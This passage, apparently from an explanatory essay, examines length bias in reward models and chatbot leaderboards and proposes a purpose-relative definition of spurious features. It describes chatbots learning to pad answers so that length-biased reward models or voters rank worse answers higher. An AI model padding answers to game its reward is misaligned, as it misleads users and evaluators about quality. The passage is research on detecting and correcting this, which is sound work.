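| Choose the longer answer | 80% | 67.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Choose the better answer | 76% | 53.5% | 100% | 100% |

The length rule predicts votes better than the quality rule in both environments. But after the padding begins, the length rule ranks the worse answer higher 70% of the time.

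### Adjusting a ranking for length

The same question arises for public rankings of chatbots. On the Chatbot Arena website, people see two answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length and formatting significantly affect how good a chatbot seems to these voters. Arena therefore offers a ranking that accounts for length and other aspects of style in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a chatbot gets no credit for them.

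For example, suppose each doubling of an answer's length adds 0.5 to its score. If two chatbots are equally good but one writes answers twice as long, the longer-writing chatbot wins 62% of the votes. After the adjustment, they tie.

Arena calls length a confounder, but length does not affect which chatbot wrote the answer. The graph is chatbot → length → vote, which has the same form as Simon's factory example, a correlation he did not consider spurious. Adjusting for length removes one of the ways a chatbot wins votes. This is a mistake if the ranking is meant to show which chatbot people prefer, but reasonable if it is meant to show which one gives better answers of a given length. Arena acknowledges that the choice of confounders is partly a judgement. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which matters to users but does not indicate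 how good the text is.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, face the same choice in a study of 2.8 million texts, including jokes, stories and scientific papers. They call a feature spurious if it predicts people's preferences "without capturing the underlying construct" they want to measure. In one test, they ask a language model whether a feature reflects a work's quality or only its context or how it was collected. They note that controlling for length changes what they are measuring, because the model then predicts people's choices among texts of similar length.

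### Which effects of length should a reward model ignore?

Researchers who try to remove length bias have to say which effects of length they want to remove, and their goals differ. *Beyond Reward Hacking* aims for counterfactual invariance to length and uses the marginal penalty, which pushes long and short answers towards the same distribution of scores. With a stronger penalty, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. Chatbots trained with the penalty also did better against a reference model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple deduction for length.

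But equal distributions are the wrong goal if longer answers are more often correct, because even a perfect judge would then give them higher scores on average. *CoLD* (2025) therefore tries to isolate the effect of length while holding correctness fixed, in reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also hold correctness fixed. They accept that scores may be related to length overall, but they don't want wordiness alone to make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, they produced a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They checked how often five reward models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, with and without the padding.

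An older reward model was much more likely to prefer the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave longer mathematical answers clearly lower scores.

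To correct both biases, Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on padded and unpadded correct answers, then removed that component from the activity before the model produced a score. On a separate set of questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer ones. The rise is an improvement under their goal of correcting the biases, because the newer model had scored long answers too low. It would be a failure if the goal were to make scores unrelated to length.

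The practical benefit was small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model make answers wordier, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs. Reward models scored the wordier answer higher 60.1% of the time. The study's standard is human preference, so the ideal figure is the rate at which people prefer the wordier answer, rather than 50%.

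Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples in which the answer with the suspect feature was always labelled worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 3.4 percentage points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and similar formatting, because the original models had already favoured these about as often as people did. By the study's own standard, training the models against this shared preference was a mistake.

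The study also shows how hard it is to change only an answer's length. In its example, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise mentions sessions of at least 30 minutes and a reduction in cortisol, a stress hormone, while the shorter answer mentions neither.

### Can a definition depend on a purpose and still be exact?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". An obvious objection is that this leaves the term undefined. A developer could call any feature spurious after it caused an embarrassing failure, and nobody could prove the developer wrong.

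But a concept can depend on a choice and still be exact. Speed depends on a frame of reference, for example, but has a definite value once someone specifies the frame. The stability definition already requires a set of environments, and counterfactual invariance requires a choice of what should not matter. We can state all of these choices together. Suppose a designer specifies:

- the target T, which is what the model should predict or measure and may differ from the recorded label;
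- the set of environments E in which the model will be used;
- the permitted properties A, which are the properties of an input that may affect the output.

A feature S that correlates with the label in training is then spurious relative to T, E and A if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- **Accuracy:** in some environment in E, a model trained with S predicts T worse than a model trained in the same way without S.
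- **Permission:** among training examples with the same permitted properties, S still helps predict the recorded label.

If a feature meets the permission condition, a model that fits the labels closely will use it in a way the designer has ruled out. This condition is almost the reverse of the conditional-independence definition, under which a feature is spurious if it adds no information about the label beyond the core features. Of Bell and Wang's four frames, generalizability concerns E, relevance concerns T and A, and the other two limit A.

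We can test the definition on the pairs of answers described above. Reward models judge quality imperfectly, so suppose that a model trained without length picks the better answer in 70% of pairs in both environments. For a model trained with length, the most accurate way to predict the votes is still to choose the longer answer every time. That strategy picks the better answer in 80% of the training pairs but in only 30% of pairs after the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

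| Purpose | T | E | A | Is length spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast which answer people will choose | Vote | Both environments | Everything, including length | No |
| Pick good answers from a chatbot that doesn't pad | Quality | Training environment | Everything, including length | No |
| Train a chatbot that may learn to pad | Quality | Both environments | Everything, including length | Yes, because of accuracy |
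| Score quality without regard to length | Quality | Either or both | Quality only | Yes, because of permission |

In the last row, length meets the permission condition because raters choose the better answer 85% of the time if it is longer and 40% of the time if it is shorter. The verdicts differ between rows only because the purposes differ. Two people who accept the same T, E and A must accept the same verdict, and data can show that either of them is wrong. For example, a company that claims length is harmless for forecasting votes can train one model with length and one without, then compare their predictions in each environment. The designer should state the three choices before seeing the results, to prevent excuses later.

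The definition doesn't say how to measure quality. Someone can check whether the answer to a mathematics question is correct, but the quality of an open-ended answer is harder to measure. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of texts written to differ in quality. In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the text designed to be better was also longer. People preferred the text designed to be better only 66.9% of the time, so length predicted the intended quality far better than the human judges did in this dataset. The researchers generated new texts to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more judgements from 12 of the annotators. They say their analysis still cannot separate a bias towards length from real differences in quality, so it cannot settle whether length meets the permission condition for texts like these.
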